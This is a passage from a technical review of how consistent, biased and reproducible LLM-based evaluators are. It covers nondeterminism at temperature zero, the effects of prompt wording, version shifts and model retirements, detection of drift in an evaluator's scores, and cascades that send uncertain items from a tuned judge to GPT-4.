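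Larger and newer models also vary at temperature zero. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026), three such models graded 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar exam three times each, on a scale from 0 to 10. Alpha was 0.998 for Claude 4.6 Opus, 0.945 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.877 for GPT-5.4 Pro. All three values are high, partly because the answers ranged from very poor to excellent. But GPT-5.4 Pro's scores for one answer had a standard deviation of 1.16 points, enough to change whether a borderline candidate passes.

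Yagubyan suggests that the remaining variation comes from rounding and from the way providers process requests in batches, though the study didn't test either explanation. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds back down to 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

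A language model performs billions of arithmetic operations for each token. A provider's servers process many customers' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order in which they add numbers. This usually makes no visible difference, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny change in the calculation can swap them, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ. An evaluator that writes a long explanation before its verdict has more places where this can happen.

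Some reasoning models don't let users set the temperature. A repeat test can also overstate consistency, because software that stores earlier responses may return the old one instead of generating a new one. Norman and colleagues turned off this storage in their tests at temperature zero. The average test-retest reliability of 16 evaluators, where 1 means perfect agreement between runs, was 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on the harder JudgeBench.

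Setting the temperature to zero, which turns off random sampling, also hides an evaluator's uncertainty without reducing it. An evaluator that would pass a letter in 51% of sampled runs will pass it nearly every time at temperature zero, and the user won't see how close the decision was. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's tests, evaluators were 1.4 to 3.0 percentage points less accurate with sampling off than with a majority vote over three sampled runs, though the vote cost three times as much. They also conclude that an evaluator is less accurate with sampling off than in a single sampled run, but the evidence for that is weak because the differences were only 0.2 to 0.7 points, no larger than the normal variation between runs.

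### Rewording the prompt

A user who changes the prompt can't tell from one new verdict whether the wording or chance caused the difference. Yagubyan therefore ran two versions of the prompt 20 times each on ten of the questions. One version called the model "an impartial judge", and the other asked it to be "a fair and unbiased evaluator" and added step-by-step instructions. The most common verdict differed between the two versions in 5 of the 20 combinations of evaluator and question.

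This probably overstates the effect of wording alone. The added steps were more than a change of phrasing, and when an evaluator's verdicts on a question are nearly evenly split, the majority of 20 can change by chance. Yagubyan didn't compare two sets of 20 runs with the same prompt, which would have shown how often that happens. Still, the result fits the PRIMEAPE tests, in which an evaluator's results often differed by several points between wordings.

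Rewording the prompt may matter less for averages than for individual verdicts. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports that different prompts made little difference to Qwen3 4B's overall results on Sage, the paper's test of self-contradiction. But an evaluator can contradict itself equally often under two prompts and still give different verdicts on many individual pairs.

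A developer can limit some of the variation by restricting the answer format. After trying several prompt templates with GPT-4.1, Wang and colleagues settled on a single "Yes" or "No" for models that don't reason first. These models write no explanation before the verdict that could differ between runs and affect it. The very steady results for GPT-4.1 came from this project, but they cover only one model on one kind of task, so they don't show that the format caused the consistency.

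It would be a bad sign if an evaluator's verdicts never changed with the wording, because they should respond when the user changes the criterion. Auto-J and Prometheus hardly seemed to respond to such changes. A test of rewording should therefore include changes that keep the meaning, which should not affect the verdict, as well as changes that alter the meaning, which sometimes should.

### When scores and choices disagree

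If an evaluator gives one response a 4 and another a 3, it should prefer the first when it compares them directly. Sage tested this on 650 questions with six answers each. Each evaluator scored every answer twice, and Sage checked whether the answer with the higher average also won the direct comparison.

On the easier set, where six models of very different ability wrote the answers, GPT-5-Chat's scores matched its choices for 77.7% of pairs, the highest rate among 13 models. Claude 3 Haiku had the lowest, at 46.2%. On the harder set, where Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six answers, the best model reached only 41.5%, and one version of DeepSeek-V3 reached 20.2%.

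With three possible outcomes, random guessing would match about a third of the time, so noise alone can't explain 20.2%. A likely reason is that the evaluator often gave two good answers the same score but still picked a winner when it saw them together. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* suggests that models score single texts against a poorly calibrated internal scale, while a second answer gives them something to compare with. The two explanations are compatible, since a coarse scale produces many ties.

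Yagubyan found a similar mismatch between scores and choices. The evaluators' average scores for the two responses to a question differed by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, yet the evaluators often kept picking the same winner. Yagubyan draws a stronger conclusion, taking this as a sign that forced choices exaggerate very small differences.

The data don't quite support that. Yagubyan's significance test compared the two sets of responses over all the questions, so a clear advantage for one response on some questions could cancel a clear advantage for the other response elsewhere. Repeated scores for one response had a standard deviation of about 0.6. With 50 scores for each response, the standard error of the difference is

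$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6^2}{50} + \frac{0.6^2}{50}} = 0.12$$

A gap of 0.36 on one question would be three times that, which is unlikely to be chance. The evaluators may have been detecting small but real preferences that a single score on a 10-point scale is too noisy to reveal. A direct comparison can show which letter an evaluator prefers, but not whether the difference is large enough to matter.

Fixed criteria may reduce such contradictions. Sage suggests that evaluators may apply different standards to different pairs of answers to the same question. It tested this by having the model write one rubric for each question and use it for every pair. On the harder set, the share of pairs whose verdict changed with the order of the answers fell by 16.1%. This supports using written criteria, though a rubric written by a person who knows the task could have a larger or smaller effect.

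### Tuned evaluators

None of the repeat-run tests above included a tuned evaluator. The best available evidence comes from Sage, which compares six tuned evaluators with their base models but measures a mixture of randomness and order effects. Each evaluator judges every pair of answers in both orders, and its instability score is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts disagree about which answer is better. An evaluator that always picked whichever answer came first would score 1, and one that picked a winner at random would score about 0.5. The table gives the scores for the harder set.

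| Base model | Untuned | Tuned evaluator | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.687 | M-Prometheus 3B | 0.490 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.687 | JudgeLRM 3B | 0.757 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.815 | M-Prometheus 7B | 0.528 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.815 | JudgeLRM 7B | 0.643 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.765 | Prometheus 2 7B | 0.592 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.573 | Skywork Critic 8B | 0.440 |

Training made five of the six models more consistent. The exception was the smaller JudgeLRM, and *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* suggests that this model learned biases from its training data. All the base models scored worse than random choice between the two answers, which suggests that many of their contradictions came from a preference for one position. Much of the improvement may therefore come from reduced position bias, which is weak evidence that the same request would get the same verdict twice.

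The most consistent tuned evaluator scored 0.440. Qwen3 4B, a newer general model half its size, did better with only a prompt, scoring 0.388. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best score, 0.250. Human annotators scored 0.332, but different people judged the two orders, so that figure includes ordinary differences of opinion. As with accuracy, using a newer base model seems to have mattered more than training an old one.

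Training could target consistency more directly. J1 already does this for position by rewarding correct verdicts in both orders, and the same approach could in principle reward an evaluator when its scores match its choices. To show this works, researchers would need to repeat identical requests to a tuned model and its base model, reword the prompts, and check the scores against the choices on tasks outside the training data.

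Decision models don't draw an answer at random, so temperature doesn't affect their verdicts. Rounding can still alter their probabilities slightly, and with a threshold of 0.5, a change from 0.501 to 0.499 reverses the verdict. A user can at least see that such a case is close and send it to a person for review.

### Consistent but wrong

Repeating a request reduces random error but not *bias*, an error in the same direction every time. If an evaluator's scores for a text have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and are on average $b$ points too high, the typical error of an average over $n$ independent runs is

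$$\text{typical error} = \sqrt{b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

If an evaluator's scores have a standard deviation of 0.6 points and a bias of 0.5, averaging four runs halves the standard deviation to 0.3 but only reduces the typical error from 0.78 to 0.58. More runs can't bring the typical error below 0.5, because averaging doesn't remove the bias.

Averaging can make a wrong decision more likely. Suppose a letter deserves a 3.6, the pass mark is 4 and the same evaluator scores the letter 4.1 on average. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the letter wrongly passes 57% of the time with a single run, 63% with an average of four runs and 95% with an average of 100. Majority votes have the same limitation. On yes-or-no questions, a vote of three raises an evaluator's accuracy from 70% to 78%, but if the evaluator is right only 40% of the time, the vote lowers its accuracy to 35%.

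The bias was large in a study of two small, locally run evaluators. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B score each of 300 responses three times on a scale from 0 to 100. Nine people scored the same responses.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Pearson correlation with human scores | 0.275 | 0.340 |
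| Average bias, in points | +23.0 | +9.5 |
| Average size of error, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |

Llama was more repeatable than the other evaluator but less accurate. Its scores were 23 points too high on average, even after Tiwari averaged the three runs. A user with some human labels could subtract those 23 points, but Llama would still rank the responses badly, as its low correlation with the human scores shows. Disagreement among the human raters doesn't explain the result, because the average correlation between pairs of raters was 0.967. All the responses came from a version of GPT-2, a tiny and very old model, so the evaluators might do better on the kind of text people now need to check.

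Norman and colleagues also found that highly repeatable evaluators can have strong position bias. Repeatability doesn't rule out this bias, because an evaluator that always chose the first response would give the same result every time. Qwen3 8B had the highest repeatability of the evaluators they tested for it, at 0.992, but its rate of preferring the first response was 19 percentage points away from the 50% expected without bias. This was the largest gap among all 21 evaluators, and the model's kappa on JudgeBench was only 0.289. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and a gap of 12.5 points.

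But high repeatability isn't a warning sign in itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.977 on the same test, had much less position bias and reached a kappa of 0.841 on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues recommend measuring repeatability and position bias together, with at least three runs per item.

An evaluator can also be consistent because it uses only part of the scale. In the Thai study, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 exam answers either 3.5 or 7.5 on a scale from 0 to 10 in half-point steps. Small changes in its assessment would rarely move a score from one value to the other, so its scoring would probably look very repeatable even though it couldn't separate a mediocre answer from an adequate one.

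Agreement among different evaluators can mislead in the same way. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had three qualified examiners and 26 models grade the 15 answers using the official grading rules. Agreement (alpha) was 0.36 among the examiners and 0.77 among the three main models, so the models look far more reliable.

Three answers caused most of the gap. In each, the candidate reached the right conclusion about a company's liability but didn't cite the section of the law that decided the matter. One examiner considered the omission fatal and gave scores of 1, 1 and 2. The other two gave scores between 6 and 8. The rules assign 0 to 1 for a correct answer with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 for one with good reasoning, but they don't specify how to score a missing citation. Without these three answers, alpha was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models.

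On the same three answers, 22 of the 26 models gave average scores of 5 or more, close to the two lenient examiners. Only GPT-5.4 Nano scored close to the strict examiner, and not consistently. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that choosing a model for its agreement with the average examiner would automatically favour the lenient reading. More runs or more models would only repeat that reading. An insurer with the same gap in its rubric would have to decide whether to pass a letter that gives the right reason for a refusal but doesn't cite the policy clause.

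## Whether others can reproduce the scores later

Suppose an insurer reports that 91% of its refusal letters passed an LLM check in 2026. A regulator might want to score the same letters again in 2027, score them on its own computers, or rebuild the evaluator from the insurer's description. Scoring them again later only works if the model still exists. Scoring them on its own computers also requires access to that model under the same settings. Rebuilding the evaluator requires everything that went into it, including any training data. The provider of a closed model can make all three impossible.

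### Names, defaults and retirements

A model's name doesn't always identify a single version. OpenAI's list of retired and retiring models, *Deprecations*, gives "gpt-4" as another name for the June 2023 version, but there was also a March 2023 version. MT-Bench requests plain "gpt-4" by default, as Maxim Saplin notes in *MT-Bench: Comparing different LLM Judges*, so a score reported without a date leaves some doubt about which version produced it. OpenAI shut down the March version on 26 March 2026, and the June version's shutdown date was 23 October 2026.

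A dated name identifies the exact version of a model but doesn't keep it available. For Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions, Scale AI names o3-mini-2025-01-31 as the model that compares each answer with the correct one. That version had the same October shutdown date. Any model tested after a judge is shut down has to be scored by a different judge, though the change probably matters less for questions with one correct answer than for essays.

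Nobody can now use the original judge to check older scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Its developers had fine-tuned Curie, a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family, to judge whether answers were true and informative. In August 2023 OpenAI announced that it would close its old fine-tuning service, and every model made with it, on 4 January 2024. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, then trained two replacement judges from the open-weight Llama 2 7B and published the weights and training code, so anyone can rerun them. Ai2 warns that they are only meant for TruthfulQA's fixed questions.

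Using several closed judges adds to the risk, because the original panel is no longer available once any one of them shuts down. Google DeepMind (2024) launched FACTS Grounding, which tests whether answers are supported by a given document, with Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges. Google DeepMind (2025) then reported results on a second version of the benchmark. The remaining dated versions of GPT-4o shut down on 14 January 2027.

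Published studies of evaluators also become hard to reproduce when the models they used are shut down. Yagubyan's 50-run tests used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, which are due to shut down on the same January day. GPT-5, one of the evaluators in PRIMEAPE, is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after the date in its full model name. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance concerns require less, but it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Some customers may be able to pay for dedicated access after a shutdown.

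A request can also change while the model's name stays the same. If a developer doesn't set the amount of reasoning, the provider's default applies, and the provider can change that default. Intermediaries can change the model too. Dust, which hosts AI agents, automatically moved agents from Grok 3 to Grok 4.3, according to its *LLM Model Refresh*. Open weights don't prevent such problems if someone else runs the model. In August 2025 the programmer Simon Willison reported that open-weight models performed inconsistently across providers. Services such as OpenRouter may send successive requests to different providers.

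Even the program that sends the requests can affect the scores. For *QuantiBias* (2026), a study of bias in compressed models, a Gemini judge labelled 150 answers and then labelled them again a day later. It first put 75 answers in a category called "endorse", but on the second day it moved 24 of them out and moved none in. Random variation would be unlikely to produce such a one-sided change. The likely cause was Google's command-line program, which had updated itself overnight and begun adding about 520 tokens before the researchers' prompt. The researchers then kept the program at one version and used Claude, whose labels had stayed stable, as their main judge.

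### An audit of twelve essay graders

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026) is the most thorough study of how scores change between versions. Sunkavalli *pre-registered* it, fixing the hypotheses and tests before collecting the data, although no outside party confirmed the date of that record. Twelve models from four providers graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's school-leaving exam. Eleven of them also graded 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained people had scored each essay.

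Every model scored every essay three times at a temperature of 0.7. For ENEM, each call returned five sub-scores, which add up to a total between 0 and 1,000. The project took 110,571 calls and cost about $460.

The models differed most in *severity*, or how harshly they graded. On average, Llama 3.3 70B scored essays 30 points above the human scores and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below, a spread of 219 points. Yet all twelve models had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, so someone choosing a model by correlation would not have noticed the difference in severity. The ENEM scores came from essay-correction websites that don't identify their raters, so the human baseline is uncertain, but the spread between models doesn't depend on it. On the ASAP essays, the models' average scores were spread over 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two trained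 raters differed by about 1%.

A correction for severity can also depend on the wording of the rubric. When Sunkavalli paraphrased the rubric, the models' ranking by severity stayed nearly the same in Portuguese (tau 0.89) but changed more in English (0.56).

The results on the halo effect are less clear. Sunkavalli measured it as the correlation that remained between a model's sub-scores after adjusting statistically for essay quality and severity. The planned comparison suggested a stronger halo in the models than in trained people, but it compared models on ENEM with people on ASAP. When both graded the same ASAP essays, no model had a stronger halo than the more affected of the two human raters. Sunkavalli ran this second test after seeing the first result and regards the question as open. In another test of six cheap models, using a separate call for each sub-score cut the median halo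 from 0.31 to 0.16.

The models were fairly consistent across runs. Nine of the twelve reached 0.8 on a measure of dependability with a single run, and the other three needed two. Repeated runs accounted for 7.8% of the variation in ENEM scores. Differences in average severity between models accounted for 16.7%, and disagreements between models about particular essays for 14.3%. Changing the model therefore affects a score much more than running the same model again.

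The same is true of changing the version. The table shows how the ENEM scores changed in five upgrades. A positive shift means the newer model gave higher scores, and both agreement measures compare the model's scores with the human scores.

| Upgrade | Average shift, in points | Weighted kappa | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.32 to 0.36 | 0.51 to 0.51 |
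| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.36 to 0.25 | 0.51 to 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.36 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.56 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.18 to 0.33 | 0.47 to 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 0.38 to 0.38 | 0.50 to 0.53 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain, and their direction varied, even between the two Sonnet upgrades. Sunkavalli had predicted that severity would change while weighted kappa stayed the same, but kappa also changed in four of the five cases. Correlation was a poor warning sign, since it rose slightly between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 even though the average essay score fell by 133 points.

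A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups would see scores fall by 133 points even if the pupils wrote equally well. Sunkavalli found that scoring 100 human-marked essays with each version and correcting for the average difference would remove this drop, leaving a typical error of 6.6 points.

Such a correction works for averages but leaves many errors in individual scores. With a pass mark of 600, the older Nova Lite failed 56% of all the essays even though their human scores were high enough to pass. After correction with 100 human-scored essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%.

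Sunkavalli also lost access to one of the audit's own models, Sonnet 4, when the provider classed it as a legacy model between the Portuguese and English rounds. The audit therefore has no English scores for it. Sunkavalli noticed when the model failed to score all 12 *canaries*, fixed essays that every model scored at intervals as a check for changes. The restriction applied to accounts like Sunkavalli's, so another laboratory might still have had access.

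All the models ran on one hosting platform, Amazon Bedrock, so the shifts could come partly from changes in its software and not only from the new weights.

### New versions with known weights

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, avoided this uncertainty by using open-weight models, each identified by a *revision hash*, a code that refers to one exact set of files. They compared pairs of neighbouring versions on machine-learning research proposals, without training any of the models.

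Qwen 3.6 27B gave higher scores than Qwen 3.5 27B, by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 31B gave lower scores than Gemma 3 27B on a set of test proposals, but the difference on a broader set was too small to distinguish from zero. Mistral Small 3.2 had a worse problem, giving the same score to 93% of the 300 proposals in the broader set. It wrote a different, specific explanation for each one, so a person reading only the explanations might not have noticed. The problem did not occur with code reviews, and rewording the prompt partly restored the variation in its proposal scores.

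Upgrading to a new version changed 37% to 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. Running the same version twice also changes some of them, but upgrading changed 12 to 35 percentage points more. An insurer that sends the best-scoring letters to its training department would therefore send different letters after an upgrade, even if the average score barely changed.

Zhang and Yang describe a version $v$ of an evaluator with a simple model. Let $z(x)$ be its assessments of text $x$ on several criteria, $w_v$ the importance it gives to each, and $b_v$ its general leniency. The function $g_v$ turns the result into a score:

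$$s_v(x) = g_v(w_v \cdot z(x) + b_v)$$

If only $b_v$ changes, the order of the texts stays the same and the user can correct the scores. If $w_v$ changes, some texts swap places. Suppose letter A is rated 5 for accuracy and 3 for tone, and letter B is rated 3 and 5. A version that gives accuracy 60% of the weight scores A at 4.2 and B at 3.8, and one that gives it 40% reverses those scores. No correction based on the old totals can reliably predict such swaps, so the user has to score the letters again. If $g_v$ becomes flat, as it seems to have done with Mistral, the scores contain too little information to be corrected, and Zhang and Yang advise against using the new version.

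### Does tuning secure reproducibility?

A company can run its own tuned evaluator unchanged for years only if it has the weights. TruthfulQA's first judge was a fine-tuned version of Curie, and it became unavailable when OpenAI retired Curie. OpenAI still shuts down fine-tuned models when it retires their base model, and from 6 January 2027 even existing customers will be unable to start new fine-tuning jobs through its self-serve platform.

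Zhang and Yang's evaluators, by contrast, had no special training, but anyone with the right files and prompts can run them again.

Some training methods produce only a small file of changes that can't be used without the base model, so storing a tuned evaluator may mean storing both. A revision hash identifies the right files, but someone still has to keep a copy of them.

A stored evaluator lets a company reproduce its old scores, but it may become less suitable for new text, such as this year's letters. Singh and colleagues found that this happened with answers from stronger models.

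### What varies when the weights are fixed

Two laboratories using the same model weights can get different scores. Most models run in 16-bit formats, which save memory but round numbers heavily. BF16, a common one, keeps only two or three significant digits, compared with about seven for 32-bit numbers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that doing some steps in 32-bit precision can reduce the differences between runs but can't guarantee identical results.

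The rounding errors also change with batch size. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that routines on graphics processors save time by dividing up a sum differently at different batch sizes. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, identified this in September 2025 as the main reason that models' outputs vary at temperature zero, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026).

Fixing the random seed doesn't guarantee the same scores. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls only the random draw between tokens, while batching can change the probabilities used in that draw. Zhang and Yang published their seeds and sampled at a temperature of 0.6, so a laboratory with different hardware might not reproduce every score.

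Engineers have developed several ways to make the output identical from run to run. *Batch-invariant* routines add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. They require new code for each operation and type of hardware, and they slow down every request, including those that don't need to be reproducible. LLM-42 instead generates text at normal speed, checks it with a fixed order of calculation, and regenerates any part that differs. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the batch size and the layout of the calculation fixed on each installation, and works with standard software. All of these methods have drawbacks, and *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) reports that deterministic modes in SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for running models, still cause noticeable slowdowns.

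Compression makes a larger change because it alters the weights. Storing each parameter in four bits instead of 16 cuts a model's size by about three quarters. The four-bit version may give different scores, even though it often has almost the same name. Sunkavalli lists compression and batching among the hosting differences that could shift severity.

For most purposes, scores don't need to match exactly. In Sunkavalli's audit, lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0 changed each model's average by at most 9 points out of 1,000, while one upgrade changed an average by 133. Batching probably has little effect on averages too, though the audit didn't measure it. An insurer that wants to confirm a 91% pass rate mainly needs the same weights and prompt. Exact reproduction matters more if a customer disputes the score of one letter that barely failed.

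### Rebuilding a tuned evaluator

Without the weights, another team has to repeat the training. This is hardest when a teacher model supplied the verdicts, as GPT-4 did for JudgeLM and Prometheus. If the developers published the verdicts, the team can still train on them. If they published only the method, the team has to collect verdicts from a newer model and will end up with a different evaluator, though possibly a better one, because the newer model's severity could differ from the original teacher's as much as it did in Sunkavalli's model upgrades.

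Human labels remain usable after a judge trained on them is no longer available. Ai2 could rebuild the TruthfulQA judges because people, not the original base model, Curie, had decided which answers were true. But Ai2 used a different base model, so agreement between the old and new judges needed to be tested.

Even with the same data and base model, two training runs usually produce slightly different weights. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* describes work by Thinking Machines Lab and a project called slime that made reinforcement learning fully reproducible, and presents exact reproduction of large models as a solvable engineering problem. Most people who build evaluators probably won't attempt this, and would find it much easier to publish the weights along with the training verdicts.

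Others can rebuild a prompted evaluator with only its prompt and model, but both must remain available. G-Eval's prompts are public, but its best results came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI no longer offers. Results varied widely when Lee and colleagues ran a plain version of the prompt on other models.

Some methods, such as GPTScore, also cannot run without token probabilities. Gao and colleagues note that owners of closed models often withhold these probabilities.

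### What a paper has to report

For someone else to rerun an evaluation, a paper and its accompanying files need to include the following.

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Provider, dated version and dates of use, or the revision hash and any compression for open weights |
| Prompt | The full text and rubric, the order of the criteria, any examples, and anything the client program adds |
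| Settings | Temperature, seed, reasoning effort, output limit, number of runs and how they were combined |
| Software | Versions of the client and inference programs, number format, hardware, and the code that extracts verdicts |
| Outputs | Every raw response, including failed and unreadable ones |
| Fixed texts | A set of texts with human labels and the evaluator's original scores |

Saving raw outputs is especially important for closed models, because others can still check the analysis for mistakes after the model has gone, even though they can't repeat the evaluation. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of models debate which of two answers was better, and one pairing's accuracy rose by 32 percentage points between the first round and the final verdict. But their software recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a first-round verdict,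 and it kept neither the raw responses nor a record of these failures. Some of the gain may therefore have come from clearer formatting in later rounds, and nobody can find out how much without running the experiment again.

The fixed texts let a user detect a change that the provider hasn't announced. In *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026), the current evaluator scores them again at regular intervals during normal use. The texts and their human labels stay the same, so a lasting change in the gap between the evaluator's scores and the labels suggests that the evaluator has changed. If the insurer's average score falls but this gap stays the same, the letters have probably become worse.

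Checking the gap with an ordinary significance test after every new score causes too many false alarms. In Li's tests, this common method raised one in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Li instead uses a kind of betting score. For one criterion scored from 0 to 1, let $g_i$ be half of (evaluator's score − human label + 1), and let $g_0$ be its average at the start. To detect an evaluator that has become more lenient, the betting score after $n$ texts is

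$$W_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \left(1 + \lambda_i (g_i - g_0)\right)$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the size of the bet, chosen from earlier results only. If nothing has changed, each factor averages 1, so $W_n$ seldom grows large. Suppose the evaluator starts out matching the human labels, so $g_0$ is 0.5, and then becomes 0.2 points too generous, which raises $g_i$ to 0.6. With a bet of 1, each text multiplies the score by 1.1. An alarm level of 40, which keeps false alarms below 5% when the user also watches for harshness, is reached after 39 texts. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, the method correctly identified a change of evaluator in all 60 runs.

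The number of texts needed to detect a shift between versions depends on the smallest shift that matters. In Sunkavalli's audit, comparing the two versions' scores on 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time, but the 19-point Opus shift needed about 100 essays. If the differences between two versions' scores have a standard deviation of 47 points, the lowest in the audit, the standard error is $47/\sqrt{20} = 10.5$ points with 20 essays and 4.7 with 100. A 19-point shift is therefore less than two standard errors with 20 essays but about four with 100.

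## Using prompted and tuned evaluators together

Tuned evaluators are usually cheap and do well on text like their training data, while a large prompted model tends to handle unfamiliar requests better. Researchers have tried to get both advantages by dividing texts between two evaluators, training a small network to correct a prompted model's scores, training a model to write the criteria, or having an untuned model review a tuned model's analysis.

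### Sending uncertain cases to GPT-4

Huang and colleagues found that tuned evaluators did badly outside their training data, so they built a cascade called CascadedEval. A tuned evaluator such as JudgeLM judges every item, and GPT-4 then judges the half on which the tuned evaluator was least certain. A cascade works only if the cheaper evaluator is less certain when it is wrong.

They measure uncertainty by *entropy*, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens. For an output of $T$ tokens, where $p_{t,v}$ is the probability of token $v$ at step $t$, it is

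$$H = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p_{t,v} \log p_{t,v}$$

If the output is a single token and the model gives "first" a probability of 0.99 and "second" 0.01, the entropy is 0.06. If it gives each 0.5, the entropy is 0.69.

Some texts would make almost any model uncertain. To allow for this, Huang and colleagues subtract the entropy of the untuned base model on the same item. A low result means that training made the model much more certain, which they take as a sign that the item resembles the training data. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the labels.

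| | JudgeLM 7B | JudgeLM with GPT-4 | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALAD-Bench | 82.8 | 96.4 | 98.8 |
| JudgeLM's test | 82.4 | 84.5 | 84.2 |
| PandaLM's test | 68.2 | 75.1 | 75.8 |
| Auto-J's test | 45.3 | 54.1 | 56.9 |
| Average | 69.7 | 77.5 | 78.9 |

With Auto-J as the first evaluator, the cascade raised the average from 69.1% to 77.2%, within 1.4 points of GPT-4, at half the API cost. GPT-4 supplied the labels for JudgeLM's test, but the results are similar when that test is excluded. The averages are then 65.4% for Auto-J alone, 75.2% for the cascade and 77.1% for GPT-4.

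Much of the improvement comes from using GPT-4 on half the items. Choosing that half at random should give 74.3%, the midpoint between the two evaluators, so the uncertainty measure accounts for about 3.2 of the 7.8 points gained. Subtracting the base model's entropy seems to add nothing. On the half that JudgeLM was most certain about, its average accuracy was 79.6% with plain entropy and 79.1% with the subtraction. A developer could skip that step to avoid running a second model on every item.

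CascadedEval reduces the tuned evaluator's weakness on unfamiliar text, but only when the evaluator has low confidence. If it chooses, with high confidence, an elegant answer that ignores the instruction, the item never reaches GPT-4. The cascade also has the privacy and reproducibility problems of a closed model, because half the items go to GPT-4.

### Why the errors have to differ

Compared with using the second evaluator for everything, a cascade changes only the verdicts it keeps from the first. The change in accuracy is therefore

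$$\text{change} = \frac{\text{kept items only the first gets right} - \text{kept items only the second gets right}}{\text{all items}}$$

Suppose two evaluators each give the wrong pass-or-fail verdict on 10 of 100 letters. If they are wrong about the same 10, no way of choosing between their verdicts can raise accuracy above 90%, although a cascade can still save money. If they are wrong about different letters, a cascade can also raise accuracy. For example, if it keeps the first evaluator's verdicts on 60 letters, 2 of them wrong, and uses the second evaluator's verdicts on the other 40, 4 of them wrong, accuracy rises from 90% to 94%.

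The same limit applies to votes, because if every evaluator gets a letter wrong, the vote will be wrong too. Numerical scores are a partial exception. If one evaluator scores a letter too high and the other too low, the average may be about right.

Huang and colleagues' results suggest that their tuned evaluator and GPT-4 made mistakes on partly different items. As the researchers sent more of PandaLM's test to GPT-4, accuracy rose at first and then fell slightly. It could fall only if the tuned evaluator was right about some items that GPT-4 got wrong.

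Combining two evaluators helps less when the second is much stronger than the first. On the 350 JudgeBench pairs in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, GPT-6 made 24 errors, and the decision model Jev was right on only 9 of them. Always picking the correct answer when the two disagreed would therefore have raised GPT-6's accuracy only from 93.1% to 95.7%. The cascades that Rao and Callison-Burch simulated mainly saved money, because cheap general models share many of the decision models' errors.

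An evaluator tuned on GPT-4's verdicts can inherit GPT-4's mistakes, so one tuned on human labels is probably better to use alongside GPT-4.

### Setting the threshold for a chosen level of agreement

Sending exactly half the items to GPT-4 is an arbitrary choice. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) instead lets the user choose how often the accepted verdicts must agree with human labels. Each item goes first to Mistral 7B, then to GPT-3.5 and finally to GPT-4, stopping as soon as a model is confident enough. If none is, the system gives no verdict. All three models are prompted evaluators, but a tuned evaluator could go first, because the method needs only a verdict and a useful confidence score.

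The user first collects human labels for a *calibration set*, which had about 400 to 500 pairs in these experiments. The user then picks a maximum rate of disagreement, $\alpha$, and an acceptable risk of missing that target, $\delta$. For a single evaluator, the method starts with a very strict confidence threshold and counts how many of the $n$ accepted verdicts disagree with the labels. If $k$ disagree, it calculates an upper limit on the true rate of disagreement:

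$$R^{+} = \max\{R : P(\text{Binomial}(n, R) \le k) \ge \delta\}$$

The method then lowers the threshold step by step and stops before the upper limit on the disagreement rate exceeds $\alpha$. Suppose $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both 10%. If 12 of 200 accepted verdicts disagree with the labels, the observed rate is 6% and the upper limit is about 8.8%, so the threshold is acceptable. If 16 disagree, the observed rate is 8% but the limit is about 11%, so the method rejects that threshold. In a cascade, each evaluator gets its own threshold and a share of the permitted risk.

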